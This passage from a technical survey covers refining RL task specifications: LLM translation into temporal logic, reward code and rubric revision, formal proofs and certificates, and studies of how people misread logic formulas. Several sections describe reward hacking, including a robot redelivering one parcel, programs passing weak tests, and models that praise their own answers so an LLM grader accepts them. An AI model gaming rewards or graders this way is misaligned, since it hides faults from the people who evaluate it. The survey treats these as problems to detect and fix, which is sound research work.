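3. It converts the remaining formulas into automata and searches for traces that some formulas accept and others reject.
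4. It judges these traces against the original text and decides which behaviour each formula should gain or lose.
5. The language models revise their formulas in response. The loop ends when the formulas converge or after a set number of rounds.

If one translation of the delivery rule allows two pickups in a row and another forbids them, step 3 can produce the trace {pickup}; {pickup}; {deliver}. Roy and Huang can also find distinguishing traces with automata, but they show each trace to the user. Here the program uses only the text, so it can't resolve a question the text leaves open. It also finds no trace to examine if every translation contains the same error.

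The method beat the best earlier one by 8 to 18 percentage points on benchmarks from which Saha and colleagues had removed ambiguous sentences. They then tried it on Virginia's driving laws, whose entries average 273 words, compared with 9 in one standard benchmark. Before any revision, four translators produced equivalent formulas for 87% of that benchmark's sentences but only 25% of the laws. After revision, the formulas met a necessary condition for correctness for 89 of the 106 laws the team reviewed, though formulas that meet this condition may still be wrong.

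Example traces can also help with the first translation. In *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (2024), a language model received traces along with a written description. In 10 of 17 tasks, its formulas were better than those it wrote without traces, and in three they were equally good.

### Choosing a success rate in advance

Sundarsingh and colleagues let the user set a target such as 95% correct translations. Their method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's unreliable confidence into a list of answers with a known chance of including the right one. The program builds a formula one operator or fact at a time.

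1. It begins with 200 tasks whose correct formulas are known. For each piece of each formula, two language models answer the question "what comes next?" ten times each.
2. For each task, the program records the lowest share of answers that the correct piece received at any point, from either model.
3. It sorts the 200 shares from highest to lowest. For a target of 95%, the 191st becomes the cut-off. Suppose this is 0.3.
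4. On a new task, the first model answers ten times, and the program lists every piece that received at least 30% of the valid answers.
5. If the list has one entry, the program adds it to the formula. If it has several, the second model makes its own list, and the program keeps the pieces that are on both.
6. If several pieces still remain, the user chooses. If the right one is missing, the user can stop the translation, which counts as a failure.

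The guarantee comes from ranking the tasks by their lowest share. If the new task comes from the same source as the other 200, its lowest share is equally likely to take any of the 201 places, so it has at least a 191/201 chance, or just over 95%, of being in the top 191. If it is, the correct piece reaches the cut-off at every step and is therefore on every list.

In tests with targets of 95%, 97% and 99%, the method translated 94.4%, 96.8% and 99.2% of tasks correctly. It needed the user's help on 0%, 2.5% and 4% of tasks. Without the second model, it needed help on 30% or more. A version that always took the most frequent answer and never asked for help was right 87.4% of the time.

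The user has to choose correctly between fragments of a formula when the program prompts them. The new tasks must also resemble the first 200, which involved moving and delivering objects. When the team tried commands about communication, conversation and exploration, the success rates fell to between 79.5% and 84.5%.

The guarantee also depends on who wrote the reference formulas. One command in the dataset told the robot to avoid a region until it had reached a certain street "while" delivering something. Two non-equivalent formulas fit this wording, but the team counted only one as correct. Sundarsingh and colleagues acknowledge that translation may get worse if the eventual user reads such sentences differently. A 95% success rate therefore measures agreement with the people who prepared the 200 tasks.

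### Rewriting reward code

Besides formulas, a language model can write reward functions. In 2023, Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward as program code, receives a summary of how training went, and revises the code. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes two successors from 2025. CARD uses feedback about the agent's trajectories to revise the code without retraining the agent for every revision. PROF extends the approach to agents that learn from recorded data instead of from their own actions.

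A training summary may not reveal that the reward is wrong. If the delivery robot exploits its reward of one point per delivery, its score might rise from 5 to 40, which looks like progress. Someone watching the robot could comment, "It keeps redelivering the same parcel." The language model could then add a list of parcels that have already earned a point, so that five parcels can never earn more than five points.

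Such an edit is easier to inspect than the neural network that PBRR adds to a proxy reward, because a programmer can read the changed lines. But the model might misunderstand the comment and penalise every pickup at the desk, in which case the robot would also stop collecting outgoing parcels there. According to the survey, reward code must compile, run and reflect what the person meant. A computer can test the first two, but someone has to check the third by looking at the code or the behaviour it produces.

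### When the specification is a test suite

When the agent is a language model that writes software, the reward can depend on whether its program passes a set of tests. Like a formula, a test suite either accepts or rejects a program, so adding a test can only make the suite stricter and removing one can only make it looser.

Suppose the agent has to write a function that removes duplicate parcel numbers from a list and keeps the rest in their original order. The suite has two tests: [4, 4, 7] must become [4, 7], and an empty list must stay empty. A program that sorts the list before removing duplicates passes both tests, and so does one that returns [4, 7] for every non-empty list. Training rewards these programs as much as a correct one.

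1. The developer collects programs that pass both tests and runs them alongside a trusted solution on new lists.
2. The sorting program soon gives a wrong answer. With three different numbers in random order, it is wrong in five of the six possible orders.
3. The developer chooses a list on which the programs disagree, such as [7, 4, 7], and works out from the task description that the answer should be [7, 4].
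4. Before adding this test, the developer checks that other correct solutions pass it.
5. Training resumes with the larger suite. Random lists in each training run would stop the agent from memorising the new answer as well.

Step 4 matters because a test can also reject correct programs. For example, it might require a particular error message that the task description never mentions. An agent that solves the task then gets no reward unless it guesses the wording. Adding more tests cannot fix this, so the developer has to relax or remove the faulty one.

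Two OpenAI audits from 2026 suggest that faulty tests are common. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 coding problems from real software projects, which people had already screened for faults. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also judged about 30% of 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, to be broken.

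The 59.4% does not apply to the whole of SWE-bench Verified, because the audit examined problems that models failed, and tests that reject correct solutions cause failures. But even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. An audit of failures is also unlikely to find tests that are too permissive, because those let wrong programs pass. Both sets of problems are used to measure models rather than train them, so the audits don't show how often training rewards are wrong. They do show that executable specifications can contain many errors even after people have reviewed them.

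### Rubrics that grow during training

Software tests can't grade an essay or an explanation of an experiment. For such tasks, a developer can write a rubric of weighted criteria. A second language model, the grader, decides whether a response meets each criterion. The response's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so meeting them lowers the score.

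*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria during training. It starts with human-written rubrics, with about 10 criteria per question for general topics and 18 for expert science. At each training step, the method does the following for every question in the batch.

1. It samples eight responses from the current model and eight from a control, which is either the original model or the version from the previous step.
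2. A language model called the extractor compares the responses in eight pairs. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into new criteria with weights.
3. It merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. The grader scores the responses on the old and new criteria together, and the agent learns from these scores.

Unlike in PBRR, a language model makes the comparisons, and people contribute only the initial rubric.

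One of the paper's examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric has a single criterion, worth 9 points, for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses mention this and score 9/9, but the second also includes an irrelevant detail about solubility. If the extractor adds a criterion worth 3 points for leaving out irrelevant details, the first response scores 12/12 and the second 9/12.

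The training algorithm then subtracts the question's average score from each response's score and divides by the standard deviation. If these were the only two responses, the results would be +1 and −1, whether the new criterion were worth 3 points or 1. When responses differ on only one criterion, its weight doesn't affect these values, so even a minor criterion can strongly affect training.

The results below are for a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use another language model to judge how often a response beats a competing one, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions. The last column shows results after training on the expert questions, and the other columns show results after training on general ones.

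| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% | 34.7% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% | 33.6% |
| Plus criteria from pairs (control: previous step) | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

Comparing pairs worked better than examining responses one at a time. However, adjusting for length shrinks the gain over human-written rubrics on AlpacaEval from 8.6 points to 2.4. Training with the human-written rubrics alone raised the unadjusted score by 16.4 points but did not raise the adjusted one. A longer response has more chances to meet a criterion, so the model may partly have learned to write more.

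Rezaei and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for adding missing criteria to the rubric. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria, some of which the rubric lacks. The error in each training update is then at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding them lowers this limit. The argument doesn't cover criteria that the person would reject, and no person approves the extractor's new criteria before they affect training. One new criterion favours a response that "avoids any process that can't be reproduced without modern technology", which might suit a question about ancient crafts but would be a strange requirement for most others.

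The grader can also be wrong about whether a response meets a criterion. Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to praise their own answers, for instance by stating that the advice they were about to give was the most relevant, and the grader often accepted this. The criterion "the advice is relevant" was reasonable, but the grader applied it wrongly. The coffee sensor has the same kind of fault when it fires with no coffee present. The fault is harder to contain here because training rewards the agent for finding responses that the grader wrongly accepts.

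### What a rubric cannot guarantee

A formula accepts a fixed set of traces, which is why a program can prove that one formula implies another, as the next section explains. A rubric gives scores, so it accepts nothing until someone chooses a pass mark. Even then, adding a criterion can loosen the rubric, so that it accepts a response it used to reject. Suppose the pass mark is 0.8 and the rubric has two criteria, worth 3 points and 1 point. A response that meets only the first scores 3/4, or 0.75, and fails. If the developer adds a criterion worth 2 points and the response meets it, the score rises to 5/6, or 0.83, and the response passes.

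A developer could avoid this problem by requiring a response to meet every criterion. But the grader would still be a language model, and its verdicts can change with the wording or with a new version of the model. In the method of Rezaei and colleagues, the grader receives the whole rubric at once, so adding a criterion could change its verdict on an existing one. Fixing the model and removing all randomness would produce a definite set of accepted responses. But nobody has a practical way to describe that set, or to prove that one such set contains another, except by running the grader on one response after another.

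The developer can still check by sampling, which means scoring the same responses with both versions of the rubric and looking for any that failed the old one but pass the new one. If there are none among 300 randomly chosen responses, the true rate of such cases is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce at least one 95% of the time. This estimate applies only to responses like those in the sample, and further training changes how the agent responds.

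## What can be proved about a refined specification?

After a refinement, a program can try to prove that the new specification implies the old one, that some run can satisfy the new one, and that the trained policy does satisfy it. Each proof rules out a different mistake, but even together they don't show that the specification matches the user's intention. All three would succeed for G ¬pickup, the tightening of the delivery draft that an idle robot satisfies.

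### Does the new formula imply the old one?

One formula implies another if every trace that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. To check whether a new formula implies the old one, a program searches for a counterexample, which is a trace that satisfies the new formula and violates the old one. It translates the new formula and the negation of the old one into finite automata, then looks for a trace that both accept. There are infinitely many traces but only finitely many pairs of states, so the program can search exhaustively, and if it finds no such trace, the implication holds.

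For the delivery robot, the old formula is the draft, G(pickup → F deliver), and the new one is the intended formula, G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)). The draft's automaton needs two states, "owing" if there has been a pickup with no delivery in the same step or later, and "settled" otherwise. The draft accepts traces that end in "settled", so its negation accepts those that end in "owing".

The intended formula's automaton has three states. It starts in "free", moves to "waiting" after a pickup, and returns to "free" when a delivery follows in a later step. If another pickup comes before that delivery, it moves to "broken" and stays there. It accepts only traces that end in "free".

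| Current pair (intended, draft) | { } | {deliver} | {pickup} | {pickup, deliver} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free, settled | free, settled | free, settled | waiting, owing | waiting, settled |
| waiting, owing | waiting, owing | free, settled | broken, owing | waiting, settled |
| waiting, settled | waiting, settled | free, settled | broken, owing | waiting, settled |

A trace that satisfied the intended formula but violated the draft would have to end in "free, owing". No sequence of steps leads there, so the intended formula implies the draft, and replacing the draft with it tightens the specification.

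In the other direction, the draft doesn't imply the intended formula. A counterexample is a trace that ends in "settled" for the draft but outside "free" for the intended formula. The single step {pickup, deliver} is one, and the trace {pickup}; {pickup}; {deliver} is another. The second trace goes through "waiting, owing" and "broken, owing". Its final delivery settles the draft's obligation, but the intended formula stays in "broken". The two formulas would be equivalent if each implied the other.

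In the worst case, the number of pairs grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas. Roy and Huang, who compare formulas in a similar way, therefore limit their search to 100,000 pairs, and a search that stops at this limit proves nothing.

The check also assumes that each fact means the same thing in both formulas. If someone widens the "deliver" label to include the corridor, the formula stays the same and the check succeeds, but the specification now accepts runs that never reach the office. When the labels change, a proof has to compare trajectories instead of traces. Ambadkar and colleagues define refinement in terms of trajectories, so AutoSpec's soundness theorem covers its changes to regions.

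### Can the agent satisfy it?

A specification that no run can satisfy also passes the implication check, so a program has to test for contradictions separately. People easily miss them, even in short requirements. Melani, Bartocci and Chiari (2025), in *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic*, give two requirements from a railway system, where a is an angle and the numbers in brackets are time steps:

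G[3,50] F[5,20] (a ≥ 80)

G[10,60] (a ≥ 80 → G[20,40] (a < 60))

Between steps 8 and 70, the upper formula requires the angle to reach 80 at least once in every stretch of 16 steps. It must therefore reach 80 between steps 10 and 25. The lower formula then requires the angle to stay below 60 for 21 steps in a row, starting 20 steps later. Those 21 steps contain a stretch of 16 in which the angle never reaches 80, so no signal can satisfy both formulas.

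Melani and colleagues' program finds such contradictions by building a tree of cases, and it saves time by skipping steps at which no new constraint begins. It works for signal temporal logic with discrete time steps and a time limit on every operator. It can also check whether the new formula implies the old one, by testing whether any signal satisfies the new formula but violates the old one.

A specification can be satisfiable only by runs that avoid the task. Consider

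G(pickup → F deliver) ∧ G(pickup → G ¬deliver),

which requires a delivery after every pickup and also forbids one. Only traces without pickups satisfy it. They satisfy it vacuously, meaning that the situation the rules are about never occurs. As with the next-step delivery rule, adding F pickup exposes the conflict, because the satisfiability check then fails.

A policy can also satisfy a sensible formula vacuously, as an idle robot does with the delivery draft. To test for this, a program can replace "F deliver" with "false", which turns the draft into G ¬pickup. If all the policy's runs still satisfy the new formula, the requirement to deliver had no effect on the result. Melani and colleagues mention a tool by Dokhanchi and colleagues that checks signal temporal logic specifications for vacuity and redundant parts.

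A specification is realisable if the agent has a strategy that satisfies it whatever its surroundings do. F office is satisfiable if someone might open the office door, but unrealisable if someone could keep it shut forever. To check realisability, a program treats the task as a game between the agent and its surroundings and looks for a winning strategy.

This test can be too strict for reinforcement learning. If the door opens with probability 0.01 at each step, a robot that keeps waiting will get in with probability 1, even though it has no winning strategy against someone who keeps the door shut. The relevant measure is then the highest probability with which any policy can satisfy the specification. A program needs the transition probabilities to calculate it.

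### How often does the trained policy succeed?

If a refined specification implies the draft, a policy that satisfies the refined version at least 95% of the time satisfies the draft at least that often.

The simplest way to estimate a policy's satisfaction probability is to run it many times. Suppose 1,000 independent runs all succeed. If the true failure rate were ε, this would happen with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when ε is about 0.003, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. Ambadkar and colleagues used 1,000 runs per edge, with a threshold of 0.99. To be 95% confident that a policy exceeds this threshold, they could have allowed at most four failures, because a policy that succeeds exactly 99% of the time has a 7% chance of failing five times or fewer.

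The success rates of a task's steps can be multiplied to get the rate for the whole task if each is measured from the states where the earlier steps leave the agent, as in DiRL. Five steps at 0.99 then give 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. The steps don't have to be independent. Suppose a team tests the second step from positions spread evenly over a room and measures 0.99. If the first step also has a rate of 0.99, but its successful runs always end in a corner from which the second step succeeds only half the time, the product is about 0.98, while the robot completes both steps only about half the time. Multiplying is also valid if each rate is a lower bound that holds from every state in the step's starting region.

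Statistical uncertainty also accumulates across steps. If a team calculates a separate 95% bound for each of five steps, it can be only about 75% confident that all five bounds are correct. Running the whole task 1,000 times avoids both problems and takes a fifth as many runs as testing each step 1,000 times.

Sampling has a more basic limitation. It works only if a finite run can show whether the agent satisfied the specification, as *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) points out. If the task is to reach the office eventually, a robot that hasn't arrived after 10,000 steps may still arrive later. Adding a deadline solves this problem but changes the specification.

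### Proving success with a certificate

A proof can cover runs of any length and every possible starting state. Žikelić and colleagues use a certificate called a reach-avoid supermartingale. It is a function V that gives each state a number, which acts as a danger level. It has to meet four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 wherever the agent can start.
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is a number greater than 1.
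- In every state outside the target where V is at most λ, the agent's next step lowers V by at least a fixed amount on average.

V starts at 1 or below and falls on average, so the chance that it ever reaches λ is at most 1/λ. (If the chance were higher, the average would exceed 1.) V is never negative, so it can't keep falling forever, and the agent must eventually reach either the target or a state where V is at least λ. It therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ, which is 95% when λ = 20.

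Žikelić and colleagues prove a tighter bound, 1 − γᴺ/λ. Here V shrinks on average by a factor γ < 1 at each step and cannot climb from 1 to λ within N steps. With λ = 100 and typical values from their test environment, the bound rises from 99% to almost 99.9%.

The CLAPS algorithm turns a SpectRL formula into the same kind of abstract graph that DiRL and AutoSpec use. For each edge it needs, it trains a policy together with a certificate, and looks for the highest success probability it can prove. It then multiplies these bounds along a path, which is valid because each bound holds from every state in the edge's starting region.

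CLAPS needs information that a reinforcement learning agent usually doesn't have. Its inputs include the equation that gives the next state from the current state, the action and a random disturbance, as well as the probability distribution of that disturbance. The state space must be bounded, and the equation must be continuous. The proof is about this model, so it may not hold for a real robot if the floor is more slippery than in the model.

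The team tested CLAPS in a nine-room environment with random disturbances. The existing certificate method could not prove any success rate for the undivided task. CLAPS found a path with three edges, certified at 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which gave 33.0% for the whole task. The robot never touched a wall in the plotted runs, so its true success rate is probably much higher. Žikelić and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may not be tight. By comparison, 1,000 runs without a failure would support a success rate of at least 99.7%, but only with 95% confidence and only for starting states drawn in the same way.

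Adding waypoints to a specification can therefore make a proof possible, as it did in the nine-room test, but each extra edge also lowers the certificate's bound by multiplying it by a number below 1. For example, two edges certified at 75% each give a combined bound of only 56%.

Later work extends certificates to omega-regular properties, which are properties of infinite runs that finite automata can check. These properties include everything LTL can express, such as G F kitchen, which SpectRL cannot express. Examples of this work are *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) and *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026).

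*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a policy satisfies an omega-regular property with probability 1, its value function under a suitable reward encodes a certificate for that property. A value function gives the expected future reward from each state. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate one, so training might produce a candidate certificate as a by-product. A program would still have to check that the estimate meets the certificate's conditions. The theory covers continuous state spaces, but the experiments use only finite ones.

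### What no learning algorithm can promise

Ideally, a learning algorithm would come with a guarantee before training starts. The standard form is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must return a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it uses can depend only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, not on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them.

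*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that this is impossible for most LTL formulas. The argument can be adapted to a delivery robot in a lift with two buttons. One button leads to the office and the other to a basement with no way out, but the robot doesn't know which is which. Each press works with probability p and otherwise does nothing.

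Suppose the task is F office, "eventually reach the office". Pressing the right button until the lift moves succeeds with probability 1, and doing the same with the wrong button always fails. If the lift never moves during training, the robot can only guess which button is right. Yang and colleagues show that any algorithm with a PAC guarantee needs at least ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p) samples, where p is the probability that a press moves the lift. For δ = 0.05, this is 230 presses if p = 0.01 and 2,302 if p = 0.001. The bound grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no number of samples chosen in advance is always enough. The same is true of the task G ¬basement, "never enter the basement".

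An LTL formula provably has a PAC algorithm if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula. For example, "reach the office within 200 steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the office" is not.

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alur and colleagues independently proved that some LTL specifications have no PAC algorithm, and also showed that LTL cannot be translated robustly into discounted rewards. The tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues traces the lack of PAC algorithms to the fragility of infinite-horizon specifications. A robot that keeps pressing the office button arrives with probability 1 if the button works once in a million presses, but with probability 0 if it never works. A tiny change in the environment can therefore reduce the probability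 of success from 1 to 0, and no fixed amount of training can reliably distinguish the two cases.

One way around these results is to know more about the environment. For example, PAC algorithms exist if someone can supply a lower bound on all the non-zero transition probabilities. Another way is to use an algorithm that reports how close to optimal its policy is after a fixed amount of training, though it may report only the uninformative range of 0 to 1.

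The simplest solution is to add a deadline, but this can change what the specification accepts. Changing "eventually reach the office" to "reach the office within 200 steps" tightens the specification, because late arrivals are now rejected. A deadline loosens "always stay out of the lab", since "stay out of the lab for 200 steps" allows the robot to enter at step 201. Adding a deadline can therefore make a safety rule learnable while removing some of the protection the user wanted.

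Ambadkar and colleagues describe SpectRL as a finitary fragment of LTL, while Žikelić and colleagues say that its avoidance requirements are not finitary. Every SpectRL formula is finitary if runs have a fixed maximum length, but without that limit even "achieve office" is not.

Training may still succeed despite these results. Alur and colleagues note that existing algorithms for LTL tasks work well in practice. A team can also test or certify a policy after training. CLAPS, for example, is consistent with these theorems because it uses known dynamics, doesn't guarantee the best policy, and sometimes returns no policy.

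### Testing a formula against a person's judgement

Checking whether a specification matches the user's intention requires asking the user. If she labels traces yes or no, a statistical test can use those labels to bound how often the formula's verdict differs from hers.

The program first fixes the final formula, then draws fresh traces at random from a chosen distribution and asks the user to label each one. Let ε be the share of traces in that distribution on which the user and the formula disagree. The chance of n agreements in a row is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε were 5% or more, the chance of 59 agreements in a row would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. For 58, the bound is 5.1%. So 59 agreements in a row give 95% confidence that the formula disagrees with the user on fewer than 5% of such traces.

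Roy and Huang prove almost the same result. They show that after P agreements, the disagreement rate is at most ε = ln(1/δ)/P with confidence 1 − δ. Bounding the rate at 5% with 95% confidence therefore requires 60 traces instead of 59, because their derivation replaces (1 − ε)ᴾ with the slightly larger e^(−εP).

The traces must be new, because the learner chose its formula to fit the old ones. If the user disagrees with the formula on one trace, the program can use that trace to correct the formula, but it then has to restart the test with new traces. Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. A formula with an error of 5% or more has up to a 5% chance of passing each test, so the chance of accepting a bad formula can reach 23% over five attempts.

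The test also depends on careful labelling. If the user mislabels 2% of traces at random, a perfect formula has about a 30% chance of passing, since 0.98⁵⁹ is about 0.30. Systematic mistakes can instead let a wrong formula pass. If she never notices a second pickup and the formula wrongly allows it, her labels will match the formula's output on every such trace.

Roy and Huang used this test on the formulas that their learner returned when it compared only three rivals at a time. With free traces, the test detected 38 of the 44 wrong formulas within 30 labels and all 44 within 60. In the simulated environments, it detected only 3 of 135 within 60 labels and 21 within 300. A program supplied the labels, so they contained no human error.

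The low detection rate in environments is consistent with the theorem, because the wrong formulas that passed disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random runs, well below 5%. The test runs averaged ten random actions, in which a robot probably seldom completes enough of a task to reveal the difference.

A trained agent behaves very differently from one that acts at random. Suppose two pickups in a row occur in one of every 1,000 random runs, and the delivery draft and the user disagree only about those runs. The draft then has a 94% chance of passing the test with 59 traces. But a robot trained on the draft may discover that collecting two parcels before delivering saves time, and do so in every run. The draft and the user would then disagree about 100% of the robot's traces, compared with 0.1% of random ones. Checking more random traces is slow, because bounding the disagreement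 rate at 0.1% would take 2,995 agreements, or more than eight hours of labelling at ten seconds per trace.

Drawing the test traces from the trained policy is more effective. If the user accepts 59 of its runs in a row, she can be 95% confident that she would accept more than 95% of its runs, whether or not they satisfy the formula. This result covers only that policy, so she has to repeat the test after any further training. The test also won't show whether the formula rejects behaviour she would have liked, because a well-trained policy rarely produces runs that the formula rejects. To find such behaviour, she also has to label runs from other sources, such as her own demonstrations.

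## Can people tell whether a refined specification says what they mean?

Someone who approves an edit to a specification accepts every behaviour that the new version allows, including behaviour she has not thought of. In experiments, people often misjudged what a formula allowed, even if they knew the logic it was written in. They make fewer mistakes when judging single runs, but each run covers only one case.

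### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults whether a set of signal temporal logic constraints would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task. The task was capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to bring a flag home while avoiding stationary red players. Each participant judged 30 of 60 cases, each with a starting position and constraints on blue's plans. They chose from three answers: every plan that meets the constraints wins, no plan can meet them, or some plan meets them but loses.

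Participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right on average, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score 33%. Half of the 60 cases were valid, meaning that every permitted plan won, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, more than the average participant.

Familiarity with formal methods helped, but not much. Its rank correlation with score was 0.28, and scores varied widely among the 13 participants with the most experience. Education also predicted correct answers in the main analysis, though its rank correlation with score was not statistically significant. The team showed the constraints as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. The length and nesting of the specifications had no significant effect either, although the longest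 had only 49 symbols.

Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic specifications interpretable. None had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

### The bias towards approving

Participants judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but they were usually wrong when the constraints allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. A reader of the delivery draft could likewise imagine {pickup}; {deliver}, see that the draft allows it, and approve the draft.

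This bias can make a reviewer's approval almost useless as evidence that an edit is good. As an invented example, suppose 80% of proposed edits are good, and a reviewer approves 70% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. An edit she approves then has an 82% chance of being good, compared with 80% before review. If a program keeps proposing bad edits until she approves one, she has only a 6% chance of rejecting the first three. Asking how confident she is may not help, because the participants who knew formal methods were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

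Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' survey data and found a similar pattern, in which people had more trouble recognising that a trace violated a formula than that it satisfied one. They suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, instead of whether a particular one is. In an approval loop, the program could show the old and new versions without identifying which is new.

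### Does practice help?

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge specifications better when they have to work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications for a simpler game as either "valid" or "invalid". One group just read the specifications. Before answering, the others had to draw three permitted paths that won to support "valid", or one permitted path that lost to support "invalid". In one of the drawing groups, a program checked that each path met the specification.

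The readers were right 62% of the time, the group that drew without feedback 66%, and the group that drew with feedback 67%. The differences in accuracy were not significant, although drawing roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. The overall average of 65% was 15 points above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The earlier 45% was 12 points above guessing, so the margin rose by only 3 points, and the games and specifications differed too.

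Feedback may have made the work less frustrating. Of the 14 participants who reported confusion or frustration, eight had drawn paths without feedback and only one had received feedback. A specification's validity no longer significantly affected accuracy, so the bias toward approving specifications may depend on how the task is set up.

Drawing good paths could also mislead people. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers came with correctly drawn paths more often than right answers did. Someone can draw three permitted paths that win and miss a fourth that loses. One participant instead imagined a robot that was trying to get caught, and asked whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that programs could look for such edge cases automatically, for example by showing runs that satisfy the formula by the smallest margin.

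### Common misreadings of temporal logic

Some errors come from specific misconceptions about the operators. In the earlier survey by Greenman and colleagues, about half of a class of 57 students read "x until y" as if y did not have to happen. A reviewer with this misconception would think that G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)) lets the robot keep a parcel forever, provided it doesn't collect another. Some people also believed that x must stop being true when y begins, which "until" does not require.

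Another common mistake is to read an "always" into a formula that doesn't have one. If the G were removed from the delivery draft, a reviewer might believe that the draft still covered every pickup. This was the most frequent misconception among users of the LTL Tutor, an online practice tool that Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*. About 254 users answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them wrongly, and 29% of the wrong answers fitted this misconception.

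*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, compared three skills: deciding whether a trace satisfies a formula, describing a formula in English, and writing a formula. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Group | Judging a trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students new to temporal logic | 27% | 48% | 66% |
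| The same course, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |
| Students who had studied LTLf, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students who had studied LTLf, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers linked to an LTLf symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so the rows can't be used to rank the groups. But in every group, judging a trace was easiest and writing a formula was hardest.

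The LTL Tutor trains people on these misreadings. It bases each wrong option in its translation questions on a known misconception, and when a user picks a wrong option, it shows a trace on which the chosen formula and the correct one differ. The error counts above don't measure whether users improved. Some evidence that active correction works comes from a tutor for another kind of logic. In *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples for Learners* (2026), 155 undergraduates used that tutor, and those who fixed faulty examples or filled in missing steps did better on the final test than those who received passive examples.

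### Checking runs instead of formulas

A user who judges whether a run matches her intention doesn't need to read a formula, so she may make fewer errors than the table suggests. How the run is displayed still matters. When Greenman and colleagues showed traces as text, thirteen answers revealed confusion about the notation. People can also improve a specification by comparing runs. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019), users wrote traffic rules for a mobile robot and then chose between paths. Twenty interactions per user were enough to improve the specifications substantially. Both methods miss faults that don't appear in the displayed runs.

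A program can choose more informative runs by looking for cases where the old and new versions of a specification disagree, as Roy and Huang do for pairs of candidate formulas. There is little evidence from human users that this helps. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that displays a formula's meaning and generates example signals. The evidence for it is that the team found it useful while writing formulas about driving.

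It also matters which disagreements people see. With the facts "pickup" and "deliver", there are 64 possible three-step traces. The delivery draft accepts 43 of them, including all 20 that the intended formula accepts. Of the 23 on which they disagree, 22 include a pickup and a delivery in the same step, which may be physically impossible for the robot. Only {pickup}; {pickup}; {deliver} shows the fault without such a step. A program that picked disagreements at random would usually show the odd traces instead, so it should group disagreements by type and show one of each. Even a complete list of disagreements leaves out faults that both versions share, such as accepting a trace in which the robot stays idle.

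Watching the retrained agent reveals behaviour that nobody thought to ask about. In the user study in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, people taught a robot to set a table, and none of the learned policies set it incorrectly in the tests. But the median similarity between the robot's inferred formula and the true one was only 0.83, where 1 is an exact match. A robot can therefore pass every demonstration with a partly wrong specification, and the error may appear only in a new setting. Watching also can't reveal good behaviour that the specification forbids, and neither can labelling a trained policy's runs.

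### Measuring agreement between a reward and a person

For reward functions, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a check that doesn't require training an agent. Their trajectory alignment coefficient measures how far a reward function's ranking of runs agrees with a person's:

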